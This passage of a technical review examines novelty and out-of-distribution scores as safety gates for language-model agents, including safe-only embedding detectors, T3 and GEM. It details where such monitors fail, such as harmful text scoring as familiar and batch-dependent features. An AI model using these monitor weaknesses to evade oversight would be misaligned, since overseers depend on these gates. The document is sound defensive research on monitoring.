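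The study used three public collections of language-model responses. People had labelled the responses in two of them, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Kadadekar kept only BeaverTails prompts with both safe and unsafe responses, and only PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt. This held the topic fixed, so a score couldn't separate safe from unsafe responses by topic alone. The third collection, Aegis 2.0, was a control with labels from a jury of language models instead of people. Its prompts were not matched.

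Kadadekar embedded the responses with two standard sentence encoders, MiniLM and mpnet, and with averages of the internal states of two Qwen2.5 language models, which have 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. He then compared two scores, similarity to the safe average and position along the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one. AUROC here is the chance that a random safe response scores higher than a random unsafe one.

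| Collection | Labels | Similarity to safe average | Safe-minus-unsafe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Human | 0.509–0.545 | 0.588–0.622 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Human | 0.457–0.501 | 0.668–0.738 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Model jury | 0.358–0.405 | 0.754–0.793 |

On the human-labelled data, similarity to the safe average scored 0.457 to 0.545, close to guessing. On the jury-labelled data, unsafe responses were usually more similar to the safe average than safe ones were. The second score used the same embeddings and ranged from 0.588 to 0.738 on the human-labelled data, so the embeddings did contain information about safety that the first score did not use.

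#### Why safe examples can't fix the direction

Let μₛ be the average safe embedding and μᵤ the average unsafe one, with every individual embedding scaled to length 1. The average score of safe responses minus that of unsafe responses is

(‖μₛ‖² − μᵤ · μₛ) / ‖μₛ‖

Safe examples determine μₛ but reveal nothing about μᵤ, so they can't determine whether this gap is positive.

Kadadekar proves this by constructing two possible sets of unsafe responses for the same safe data. Suppose the safe average has length 0.6 and points in direction *e*, so safe responses score 0.6 on average. In the first case, 60% of unsafe responses lie exactly at *e* and 40% at −*e*. They average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is lower than the safe responses, so the rule orders the two averages correctly. In the second case, 95% lie at *e* and 5% at −*e*. They average 0.9, which is higher than the safe responses, so the rule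 gets the order wrong. Someone who had only the safe responses could not tell which case applied.

The average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses pointed in similar directions, with cosines from 0.825 to 0.999, but the unsafe average was often longer. Since every embedding has length 1, a longer average means that the unsafe responses in those cases were bunched more tightly around the shared direction than the safe ones.

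Along the direction μₛ − μᵤ, the safe examples' average score is at least as high as the unsafe examples', because the gap between the two averages is ‖μₛ − μᵤ‖², which can't be negative. This doesn't determine how much the individual scores overlap.

#### How much unsafe data it takes

In principle, unlabelled data could replace the unsafe examples. If a share π of an unlabelled collection is unsafe and the rest resembles the known safe responses, subtracting the collection's average from the safe average gives π(μₛ − μᵤ). This vector has the right direction, but when π is small it is short, and chance differences between the two collections can outweigh it. With 5% unsafe responses, the AUROC fell to between 0.460 and 0.563. Using 80 to 634 labelled unsafe responses, depending on the collection, recovered most of the lost accuracy. A real agent's logs probably contain far less than 5% harmful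 behaviour, so a company would be wise to collect some examples of harm.

Even the better score, the safe-minus-unsafe direction, rejected far too many safe responses to be usable as a filter. Kadadekar set thresholds meant to let through 5% of unsafe responses. With MiniLM, the safe-minus-unsafe direction accepted 17.0% of safe responses on PKU-SafeRLHF and 24.5% on Aegis, while similarity to the safe average accepted 6.1% and 1.9%. On BeaverTails, both accepted about 8% of safe responses.

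Kadadekar limits his conclusion to scoring responses by their cosine similarity to a single average of safe ones. It doesn't cover methods that estimate how densely safe examples fill the space, encoders trained for safety, or classifiers trained on both safe and unsafe responses. The study used only English responses and two families of encoder, relied on existing labels, and didn't test attacks or measure actual harm. His conclusion therefore doesn't contradict the much better results of Ganguly and colleagues, whose detector models how safe texts are distributed rather than using a single average. But a density method also relies on the assumption that unsafe cases lie where safe ones are rare, and safe examples alone can't confirm that.

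### Feature collapse

An encoder can also erase differences between inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes this problem, called feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same region of its feature space as familiar ones. The measured distance between them will then be small, however unusual the unfamiliar input is.

Collapse happens because a classifier only needs to keep the differences that help it predict its labels. Suppose a company trains a network to sort agent sessions into disk cleanups and software updates, using only sessions from staging servers. Every example shows signs of a staging server, so those signs don't help with the sorting, and training may discard them. If it does, the network will place a cleanup on a production server close to the familiar cleanups.

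*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that this is a general result of training on a single domain. Starting from a pretrained model that represents many domains doesn't prevent it, because further training on one domain removes the distinctions between them. An unchanged pretrained model keeps those distinctions but can't reliably detect unfamiliar classes within a domain. Ganguly and colleagues mention a similar conflict in language models, where the fine-tuning required for a task damages the geometry used for detection.

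Two methods from 2020 try to prevent collapse by making the network preserve distances. If *h(x)* is the network's representation of input *x*, they aim for

*L*₁ · *d(x, x′)* ≤ ‖*h(x)* − *h(x′)*‖ ≤ *L*₂ · *d(x, x′)*

for positive constants *L*₁ and *L*₂. The lower limit stops different inputs from landing in the same place, and the upper limit stops tiny changes from having huge effects.

The first method, DUQ, comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). It gives each class a centre in feature space and measures uncertainty as the distance to the nearest centre. A penalty during training helps preserve distances. DUQ still serves as a baseline, and *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, includes it.

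*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) proposed the second method, SNGP. It limits how much each layer can stretch its input and replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. In tests on image classification and chatbot requests, it was competitive with an ensemble of networks at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

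Both methods preserve a distance that must already exist. Liu and colleagues assume a meaningful distance between inputs and suggest, for text, similarity in meaning between sentences as an example. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that such a distance can be hard to choose for high-dimensional data, and that the limit on stretching in methods like SNGP corresponds to ordinary Euclidean distance.

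A poor input distance can make the remedy harmful. If the staging and production commands are 0.02 apart as inputs and *L*₂ is 2, the network must keep them within 0.04 of each other. It can't learn to move them farther apart than that, even from examples that show how different their consequences are.

### Distances built from consequences

The bisimulation metric starts from the consequences instead. Let *R(s, a)* be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *P(s, a)* be the probability distribution over the next state. The distance between states *s* and *t* is

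*d(s, t)* = maxₐ [ |*R(s, a)* − *R(t, a)*| + γ*W*(*P(s, a)*, *P(t, a)*) ]

The discount factor γ is below 1. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance *d* between paired next states under the pairing that makes this average smallest. The definition defines *d* in terms of itself, but calculating it repeatedly from a starting guess of zero converges to a unique answer.

Suppose deleting a staging database has a reward of 0, deleting a production database has a reward of −1, and the two states are otherwise the same. Their distance is 1, no matter how similar their transcripts are. If the same action leads from one harmless-looking state to the staging deletion and from another to the production deletion, those earlier states are 0.9 apart with γ = 0.9. One step before that, the distance is 0.81. The metric therefore reflects a danger several steps ahead. Two states with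 the same consequences are at distance 0, even if they are worded differently.

Under this distance, the best total reward achievable after taking a given action in *s* differs from the best achievable after taking it in *t* by at most *d(s, t)*, a Lipschitz condition with a constant of 1. A small distance therefore limits the loss from reusing an action, which is the kind of guarantee a gate needs, provided that the reward properly reflects harm.

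The usual learned versions train an encoder so that the distance between two embeddings matches the difference in observed reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next embeddings. Many consider only the actions the current policy takes, instead of taking the maximum over all actions. This makes the distance much easier to learn, but the distance can then miss the dangers a safety gate is meant to catch. If the agent has never deleted a database, the staging and production states may have identical rewards and futures under its policy, and their distance will be 0. Sparse rewards can cause a similar problem, because if every reward in the data is 0, the encoder can satisfy the training target by mapping all states to one point.

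Both parts of the formula are hard to supply for open-ended language tasks. The reward has to reflect how bad losing customer records is compared with running out of disk space, for tasks that nobody has listed in advance. The transition model has to predict what a command will do on a particular server, including effects that depend on hidden permissions and backups. The maximum is taken over every command the agent could write.

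BiPACE uses the angle between the agent's internal representations as a proxy for consequences, and Parupudi's results suggest checking the geometry of those representations before relying on that angle.

### Surprise in a world model

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after an action. It allows novelty to be defined by how wrong the prediction is instead of how far the state is from earlier ones. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (ICML 2025), Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues used prediction error to detect lasting changes in how an environment looks or behaves.

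They built their detector on DreamerV2, which represents the current situation by a compact code *z*. It predicts *z* from the history *h* and revises the prediction when the current image *x* arrives. Let *K(A)* be the difference between the code distribution based on both history and image and the one based only on information *A*. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and otherwise positive. An observation counts as normal if

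*K*(history) ≤ *K*(nothing) − *K*(image)

In familiar surroundings, the history predicts the code well, so the left side is small. With invented values of 1 for history, 6 for nothing and 2 for the image, the condition is 1 ≤ 6 − 2, which is true, so there is no alarm. If something unexpected appears, the values might change to 5, 6 and 3. The condition 5 ≤ 6 − 3 is false, so the detector raises an alarm. Nobody has to choose a threshold, which helps because choosing one usually requires some idea of what the novelties will look like.

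Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robot control. They introduced changes such as lava in a grid world and invisible cars in a road-crossing game, and reported that the method did better than earlier detectors.

The method suits an agent that can stop after the first sign of trouble. It is less useful when the first mistake is irreversible, because the comparison needs the observation that follows the action. They also note that a change may become apparent only after several actions. There is also no surprise if a world model predicts a disaster accurately. If deleting a production database returns the same "done" message as deleting a practice copy, a model that predicts tool output would be right both times.

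### Latent safety filters for robots

Latent safety filters use a world model to look ahead instead. They are a recent approach for robots whose hazards are hard to describe with coordinates, such as spilling the contents of a bag. The robot's camera images become a learned state *z*, and a world model *f(z, a)* predicts the next state after action *a*. A classifier trained on labelled examples supplies a safety margin *m(z)*, which is negative when the robot has already failed. The filter then learns a value

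*V(z)* = min( *m(z)*, maxₐ *V*(*f(z, a)*) )

A positive value means that, according to the model, the robot is safe now and some sequence of actions will keep it safe. Before each action, the filter checks the value of the predicted next state. If that value is too low, the filter switches to the action with the highest value.

Suppose a robot arm is holding an open cup at an angle. Nothing has spilled, so the margin is 0.3. Tilting the cup further would lead to a state with a value of −0.1, from which the model predicts a spill whatever the arm does next. Levelling it would lead to a state with a value of 0.2. The filter blocks the tilt and levels the cup, no matter how many times the robot has seen a cup at that angle.

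Such a filter depends on the accuracy of its world model, which may wrongly predict a safe outcome in a situation unlike any in its training data. Some versions therefore train several models and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure that the agent should avoid. Novelty then indicates where the predictions are unreliable, while the margin and the value represent the danger.

These learned states still represent physical scenes, which mostly change continuously. A cup tilts through many angles before it spills, so both the training data and the robot's own movements usually include states leading up to the accident. Text commands have no such intermediate steps, so a filter on a server agent might not be able to detect the value falling.

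## Out-of-distribution scores on text: what they catch and where they reverse

A designer without a world model of a company's server can still compare each new prompt with stored safe ones. Ganguly and colleagues made the strongest case for this at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their detector, T3 (Trust The Typical), learns only from safe prompts. It separated offensive social-media posts in the OffensEval collection from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.994. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, it reached only 0.58 to 0.68. The gap matters for a server agent because its dangerous commands will seldom contain insults.

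### How T3 scores a prompt

Three encoders each turn the prompt into an embedding. In each embedding space, T3 computes four features from nearest neighbours, for some small number *k*:

- Precision is 1 if the new prompt falls inside a ball around any reference prompt, and 0 otherwise. Each ball just reaches that reference prompt's *k*th nearest neighbour in the reference set.
- Density is the number of those balls that contain the new prompt, rescaled.
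- Recall uses a ball around the new prompt, which just reaches its *k*th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test. It is the share of reference prompts inside that ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the ball around the new prompt contains at least one reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

This gives twelve numbers per prompt. Ganguly and colleagues fit a model to these numbers for safe prompts, then gave a new prompt a higher score the worse its numbers fit that model. They tried a Gaussian mixture, which adds up several bell-shaped distributions, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the safe examples.

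They also prove that, with enough data, average coverage is highest when the tested prompts come from the same distribution as the reference prompts. The theorem applies to any difference between the two groups, so a change of subject can lower coverage as much as a change from safe to harmful prompts.

Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the batch, which is odd for a safety gate. If *k* is 5, a harmful prompt that lies 0.6 from the nearest safe reference prompt can get either coverage score. In a batch of similar attacks, its fifth-nearest neighbour might be 0.3 away, so a ball of that radius around it contains no reference prompts and coverage is 0. In a batch of ordinary prompts, the fifth-nearest neighbour might be 0.7 away, so the ball contains at least one reference prompt and coverage is 1.

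When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two features, FPR@95 on four collections rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. An agent that checks one command at a time, with mostly harmless commands before and after it, probably won't get a rate under 2%.

### What the error rates count

Ganguly and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval. They define this metric as a false-alarm rate, but their published values fit the opposite convention, in which it is the rate of missed harmful prompts. One test used 46 attack prompts and 250 safe ones. The reported 4.35% is 2 out of 46, and no whole number out of 250 gives that percentage. Another test used 600 toxic prompts and 1,500 safe ones, and the reported 22.17% is 133 out of 600.

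T3 seems to miss 2.0% of the offensive posts at a threshold that flags 5% of safe prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, that threshold produces about fifty false alarms for each correct one, compared with about twenty under the stated definition.

The claimed 37-fold improvement on OffensEval also needs a correction. It is relative to DuoGuard, a safety classifier with an FPR@95 of 75.2%, but the same table lists a lower rate of 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial moderation service. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, Perspective API did slightly better than T3, with an AUROC of 0.971 against 0.968. T3's results are still impressive because it achieved them without any harmful examples.

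### Abuse and attacks give different results

The table compares T3 with two simpler scores that Ganguly and colleagues tested on text embeddings. The ranges for T3 cover its two versions.

| Collection | T3 | Nearest-neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.989–0.994 | 0.803 | 0.726 |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.987–0.991 | 0.772 | 0.629 |
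| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958–0.968 | 0.425 | 0.272 |
| JailbreakBench (attacks) | 0.759–0.862 | 0.672 | 0.536 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.758–0.810 | 0.560 | 0.415 |
| MaliciousInstruct (malicious requests) | 0.759–0.828 | 0.379 | 0.224 |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 0.608–0.728 | 0.221 | 0.252 |
| XSTest (harmful or harmful-sounding) | 0.580–0.679 | 0.450 | 0.229 |

Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.224 on malicious requests, so a gate based on it would stop many safe prompts before it stopped the malicious ones. The same distance did well on toxic text in an illustration in the same paper. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a distance score will work on another.

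The reversal probably has to do with how varied each collection of prompts is. A broad collection of safe prompts contains poems, lists, code and pasted articles, many of them far from the average. Collections of attacks often contain short, plain requests that resemble one another. If those requests are fairly close to the safe average, they will rank as very normal by distance.

T3 may avoid this partly because of its batch features. Tightly grouped attacks have close neighbours in the batch, so the balls around them are small and contain few safe prompts. This compactness causes errors in a simple distance score but helps T3, provided the attacks arrive in the same batch.

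Even T3 missed 78% to 88% of the BeaverTails prompts at a threshold that passes 95% of safe ones. Its results also vary with the encoders. When Ganguly and colleagues used larger embedding models to give the simpler scores a fair chance, the better version of T3 reached only 0.89 to 0.90 on OffensEval. However, with only about 1,000 safe examples, T3 already had an AUROC of around 0.90 on most collections.

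### Harm or the source of the text?

In most of these tests, the harmful examples came from one collection and the safe ones from another. OffensEval contains social media posts, while the safe prompts are instructions and questions for a language model. A detector could separate the two by recognizing posts, without detecting offensiveness. OffensEval also contains inoffensive posts, and scoring those against the same reference set would show how much of the 0.994 depends on offensiveness.

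The same doubt applies to the results in other languages. Ganguly and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.98 for harmful prompts in each of 14 languages, with a detector they describe as trained only on English. They conclude that harmful prompts have a similar geometric pattern in every language. But if the safe comparison prompts were English, a Japanese prompt would stand out whether or not it was harmful. Comparing harmful and harmless Japanese prompts would show whether the detector can distinguish harm from a change of language.

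They also tested T3 on 46 attacks that disguise harmful requests as a student's questions, for example by starting with "I am studying chemistry". The AUROC was 0.98, but the safe examples came from Dolly, a general collection of instructions that may contain few questions in that style. The test didn't measure how many similar questions from real students T3 would flag.

In WildGuardMix, another collection, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as a target if it was harmful or adversarial in form. Flagging a harmless prompt phrased like an attack therefore counted as a success. T3's AUROC of 0.86 to 0.89 on the human-labelled part measures how well it detects prompts with either property.

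Two tests drew both classes from a single source, and their results conflict. The test with the worse result used HH-RLHF, in which people chose the better of two responses. Ganguly and colleagues treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and every method they tried scored about 0.5. They attribute this to the data, because many chosen responses contain profanity and the embeddings of the two responses had a cosine similarity above 0.95. The labels are also poor for this purpose, since a rejected response may only be less helpful. Their appendix lists HH-RLHF as a source of the safe reference set, but the main text names only three other collections.

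The encouraging test used OR-Bench, a benchmark with harmless prompts that language models often refuse and a set of toxic prompts. T3 separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. This is the best evidence that T3 can detect something about harm, beyond where a prompt came from. However, the reference set was 3,500 of the benchmark's own harmless prompts instead of the usual general collection. The result therefore shows that T3 can learn to accept a difficult kind of safe prompt from thousands of examples, but not whether it would accept such prompts without them.

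We could have answered that question from the XSTest results if Ganguly and colleagues had stated which prompts they counted as harmful. If those included the harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, an AUROC near 0.5 would partly reflect T3 correctly scoring them as ordinary.

### Matching the length

Length can also separate safe from harmful text without any information about harm. Saghir measured how much length contributes by sorting texts into bins of similar length and drawing equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each bin. In one collection of text messages, spam was on average 2.34 times as long as ordinary messages. After this matching, the ratio was 0.98.

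One of the scores he tested combines how scattered a model's representations of the words are with how much those representations change between layers. When the texts being compared were similar in length, its AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530 on spam, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and from 0.836 to 0.455 on jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety training).

Matching texts by length can also raise a score. On spam, it raised another method's score from 0.528 to 0.805. That method measures how unevenly a text's distance from normal examples changes across layers. Matching also changes which texts are in the test. Only 30% of the spam inputs remained for Saghir's main score, so the matched results describe messages of intermediate length and may not hold for very short or very long ones.

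Transcript length is an especially likely source of error when scoring agents. Transcripts grow as the agent works, and long tasks may involve more dangerous steps. A score that mostly tracks length could therefore seem to detect danger in past sessions, then raise a false alarm whenever a harmless task runs long.

### Useful features, wrong order

Saghir's main score uses nine numbers that describe how a language model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between these numbers and those of 200 to 250 normal examples. On new hate-speech data matched for length, it had an AUROC of 0.444, so the hateful posts tended to look more normal than the others. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers.

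The classifier's result is modest, but it shows that the features contain some information about hate speech and that distance was a poor way to use it. This resembles Kadadekar's result with averages of safe responses, except that the score here also accounts for how much normal examples vary in each direction.

Toxic conversations gave a similar contrast, 0.656 for the classifier and 0.457 for distance. Jailbreak prompts and spam kept the intended order in the development data, with AUROCs of 0.850 and 0.848, but these fell to 0.657 and 0.742 on new data from the same sources. The jailbreak figure is doubtful because only 18 prompts per class remained after matching, and the harmless and jailbreak prompts originally came from different places.

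#### A farther centre and a smaller distance

A group's average squared distance from the reference mean is again a centre term plus a spread term. Suppose normal texts have a centre term of 0 and a spread term of 9, and hateful texts have a centre term of 1 and a spread term of 7. The hateful group's centre is farther out, but its average squared distance is 1 + 7 = 8, compared with 0 + 9 = 9 for the normal group.

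In Saghir's new hate-speech data, the centre term was 0.38 higher for hateful posts than for other posts, but the spread term was 2.08 lower, so the total was about 1.69 lower. For spam, the centre term was 5.09 higher and the spread term was 4.34 higher, so distance ranked spam correctly.

The averages don't fully determine the ranking. In one dimension, two normal texts at −3 and 3 and two hateful ones at about −1.65 and 3.65 give the terms in the example above. One hateful text is farther out than both normal texts and the other is closer than both, so the AUROC is 0.5 even though the hateful average is lower.

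Saghir therefore tested the effect of spread. He moved each anomalous point towards or away from its group's centre until the anomalous and normal groups had equal spread. This raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545 on hate speech and from 0.457 to 0.572 on toxic conversations. On spam, where the anomalous group had been more spread out, it lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. These results support the explanation, but the adjustment can't repair a detector because it requires knowing which texts are anomalous. It may also create combinations of numbers that no real text would produce.

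#### Possible repairs

Reversing the score for every task would not work, because the AUROC on spam would fall from 0.742 to 0.258. A designer would need labelled examples of each kind of harm to know when to reverse it, so the detector would no longer rely on safe data alone.

Saghir tried flagging any distance that is rare among normal examples, whether unusually small or unusually large. This would help with a tight Gaussian cloud, but it did little to improve detection on these texts. On one collection of toxic comments, the AUROC rose from 0.468 to 0.502, which is still about chance. It fell from 0.748 to 0.666 on jailbreak prompts and from 0.831 to 0.691 on spam.

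Switching scores only moves the problem to another task. The next table gives Saghir's development results for three scores after length matching. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts each next piece of the text.

| Normal against anomalous | Perplexity | Nearest neighbours in embeddings | Layer-to-layer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic and toxic conversations | 0.591 | 0.336 | 0.410 |
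| Harmless and jailbreak prompts | 0.760 | 0.684 | 0.847 |
| Other posts and hate speech | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.398 |
| Ordinary messages and spam | 0.298 | 0.925 | 0.867 |
| World news and sports news | 0.539 | 0.924 | 0.751 |

Spam may score low on perplexity because it is formulaic, whereas messages between friends contain abbreviations and private references. Scores based on neighbours in an embedding space detect spam and sports news very well, and both differ from the normal texts in subject. These scores do badly on toxic conversations, where both the normal and toxic examples come from people talking to a chatbot. Their AUROC on new toxic conversations was only 0.302.

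#### How far the reversal extends

The evidence for reversal is weaker than it appears from the most striking numbers. On the new toxic conversations, the 95% interval for the AUROC of the layer-to-layer distance ran from 0.374 to 0.540, which includes 0.5, the score for guessing. A first test on Civil Comments gave 0.478 and was also inconclusive. Saghir then fixed the procedure before running it on a separate part of the collection, and found a small reversal, with an AUROC of 0.467 and an interval of 0.448 to 0.487.

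The clearest new reversal involved irony rather than harm. With ordinary tweets as the reference, the out-of-distribution score detected ironic tweets with an AUROC of 0.435, and the whole interval lay below 0.5, so ironic tweets tended to score as more familiar than ordinary ones. A classifier trained on labels reached 0.614 with the same features.

Saghir found no further clear reversals in ten other data sets. The distance ranked anomalies correctly in five of them, and the other five were inconclusive. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters. So it would be wrong to expect harmful text to look familiar in general. But a designer cannot tell from the safe examples whether the ranking will reverse for the next kind of harm.

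### Likelihoods that favour foreign images

Image researchers had met the same problem earlier, when they used low likelihood as a sign of novelty. A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and can assign a likelihood to a new input. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained such models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

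The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. The house numbers averaged 2.389 and the new CIFAR-10 photographs 3.464. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference of 1.075 adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Three different types of generative model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, and stopping training early didn't prevent this.

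Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to where the data lie and how much they vary. For example, suppose a model has learned perfectly that each coordinate follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. New data of this kind have an average negative log-likelihood of about 2.05 bits per dimension. Foreign data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 average only about 1.51, because they again form a tight group close to the centre, where the curve peaks.

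It also fits the fact that the effect ran in only one direction. A model trained on house numbers didn't assign higher likelihoods to animals and vehicles.

### Why a perfect density would not be enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain even if these models matched the true distribution exactly. A probability density is an amount of probability per unit of space, so it depends on the units used to record the data.

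Suppose a server agent has deleted folders ranging from 1 megabyte to 10 gigabytes, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the gate records the logarithm of the size, every size in that range has the same density. If it records the size in megabytes, a 1,000-megabyte folder has a hundredth of the density of a 10-megabyte folder. Both records contain the same information, but a threshold on density could flag the larger folder only when sizes are recorded in megabytes.

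Le Lan and Dinh prove a much more general version for continuous data. For almost any choice of scores, some reversible re-coding of the data makes the density at each point equal to the chosen score. A re-coding can therefore make the rarest-looking inputs look the most normal.

Even if the data must follow a standard shape, the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one can be swapped without changing the overall distribution, provided there are at least two dimensions. So a close Gaussian fit to safe embeddings can't by itself show that harmful ones will fall where density is low.

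Another example in the paper uses coloured pixels. About one pixel in 1,000 is white and nearly all the rest are close to black, so a person would pick out the white ones. The dark pixels are spread over a volume of colours 1,000 times as large as the white pixels are, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but the densities match only if it is 1/1001.) A density threshold flags neither group, but does flag a particular dark grey with a density of 0.0001.

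The argument depends on Le Lan and Dinh's explicit principle that, with unlimited data, reversibly re-coding the input should not change a detector's answer. A designer could reasonably reject this principle, because the whole point of using an encoder is to choose a good representation. But then the choice of encoder includes an assumption about which differences are dangerous, and safe examples can't test that assumption.

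Their proof applies to detectors that model embeddings, which are continuous, but not directly to raw text, which is discrete. A similar choice still arises with text, because probabilities depend on what counts as the same event. Deleting the production database may count as routine if a gate records all database deletions as one category, but as new if it also records the database's name.

Le Lan and Dinh suggest dividing the density of normal data by a background density, which cancels the effects of re-coding. But the designer then has to specify the background density, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like.

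### Far from the data and from somewhere else

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the missing information explicit. The probability that an input *x* is foreign depends on the ratio

*p*(*x* | foreign) / *p*(*x* | familiar)

To judge whether an input is foreign, we need to compare its probability among foreign data with its probability among familiar data, and a model of familiar data estimates only the second. An input can be rare among familiar data and even rarer among foreign data, in which case its rarity is no reason to think it foreign.

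In one of their examples, familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data follow the same curve centred on 2. The correct model of the familiar data rates values as more foreign the further they are from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A model that wrongly places the familiar data extremely far to the left rates values as more foreign the further right they are, which gives an AUROC of about 0.921. The second model scores higher despite fitting the familiar data far worse, because the foreign data happen to lie to the right. If they were centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would be about 0.079.

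The effect also appeared in real image features. Li and colleagues took the model behind a common Mahalanobis detector and gradually worsened its fit to the familiar images. As they did, the detector got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images.

They also measured how much worse detectors perform because they don't know which directions matter. On several image classifiers, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. Finding those directions required examples of the foreign images, and the best directions for detecting one collection made detection worse on others. Tuning a gate on insults might therefore make it worse at detecting something else.

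Li and colleagues tested a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which it did with 96.3% accuracy. They gave it examples from two other datasets and used its uncertainty as the novelty score. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 92% of the examples from one dataset and more than 95% from the other, SNLI. SNLI poses the same kind of task, so the model may have been able to answer some of its examples correctly. A safety gate would be right to accept those examples, even though accepting them counts as a failure of OOD detection.

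Li and colleagues' strongest criticism concerns classifiers trained on a narrow set of labels. A network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs almost the same way as cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. This objection applies less to T3, which uses general-purpose encoders. Li and colleagues agree that broad training helps. But even with the largest general image model they tested, a classifier trained on both familiar and foreign images could not fully separate the difficult ones, and the best ordinary detector did considerably worse.

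Adding examples of foreign data to the training set helps only to a limited extent. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognized bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. By analogy, a gate trained on examples of data theft may do little against a new kind of destructive command that resembles routine maintenance. Training a classifier to be uncertain about a broad set of outliers also reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, so making a system more cautious about novelty can make it worse at handling novel inputs.

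Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misspecified, which seems too strong as practical advice. A score can be useful without estimating the right probability, as long as the foreign inputs happen to fall in the region it flags. T3's results on abuse show that this can happen with text. The criticism still means that someone has to check whether it holds for each kind of harm separately.

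### Which harms stand out

These scores work best when harmful text also differs from the safe set in subject, style or format. Ganguly and colleagues found that when the safe set consisted of mathematics problems, nearly every method detected questions about philosophy or cooking almost perfectly. A company whose agent only answers questions about invoices could use such a score to block other requests. Crude abuse is also easy to detect if the safe set contains only polite instructions.

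Some attacks on agents may stand out for similar reasons. Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker plants in text the model will read. In Saghir's tests, the layer-to-layer distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.711. That is too low for the distance to serve as the only gate, but it could help decide which inputs a slower check should examine first.

Harmful requests written in ordinary language are much harder to detect with a novelty score. A fraudulent payment request may use the same template as a genuine one, and a destructive command may have the same form as a cleanup command the agent ran last week. The score may then be no better than guessing, or it may rate the harmful request as especially normal because the request follows the template so closely.

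A company can test which case applies before relying on a score. It would need safe and harmful examples from the same source and of similar length, and it would have to decide in advance which scores count as suspicious. It should also place each harmful example among ordinary traffic, so that the detector can't benefit from processing many attacks together.

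## Novelty gates on language-model agents, from alarm to response

T3 checks a prompt once, before a model answers it. A gate on an agent has to judge every step of a task, and a person or program has to respond to each alarm. Several research groups have built detectors for agents since 2025. In tests, these detectors can often recognize unfamiliar tasks or faulty plans. There is much less evidence about harm, and few of these tests cover what happens after an alarm.

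### Distance bands for phone and computer screens

GEM, the gate by Wu and colleagues, works with agents that look at a screenshot and choose an action such as a tap or a scroll. At each step, GEM takes an embedding of the screenshot and the user's instruction from the agent's encoder. It then measures the Euclidean distance from this embedding to the centroid, the average embedding of the training examples.

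The distances of the training examples form clusters, so Wu and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves, to them. They choose the number of curves with a statistical criterion that penalizes extra ones. A step passes if its distance is within three standard deviations of any curve's centre. Otherwise GEM raises an alarm.

Suppose one curve has a centre of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a centre of 14 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The bands run from 8.5 to 11.5 and from 12.8 to 15.2. GEM raises an alarm for a step at distance 16, as an ordinary distance gate would. It also raises one for a step at 12, which falls between the bands, and for a step at 5, which is closer to the centroid than almost any training example. GEM can therefore catch an input near the centroid when the training examples lie in a thin shell around it.

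GEM's drawback is that it reduces the whole embedding to one number, the distance from the centroid. Two steps at distance 10 get the same result even if they lie on opposite sides of the centroid and only one is near any training example.

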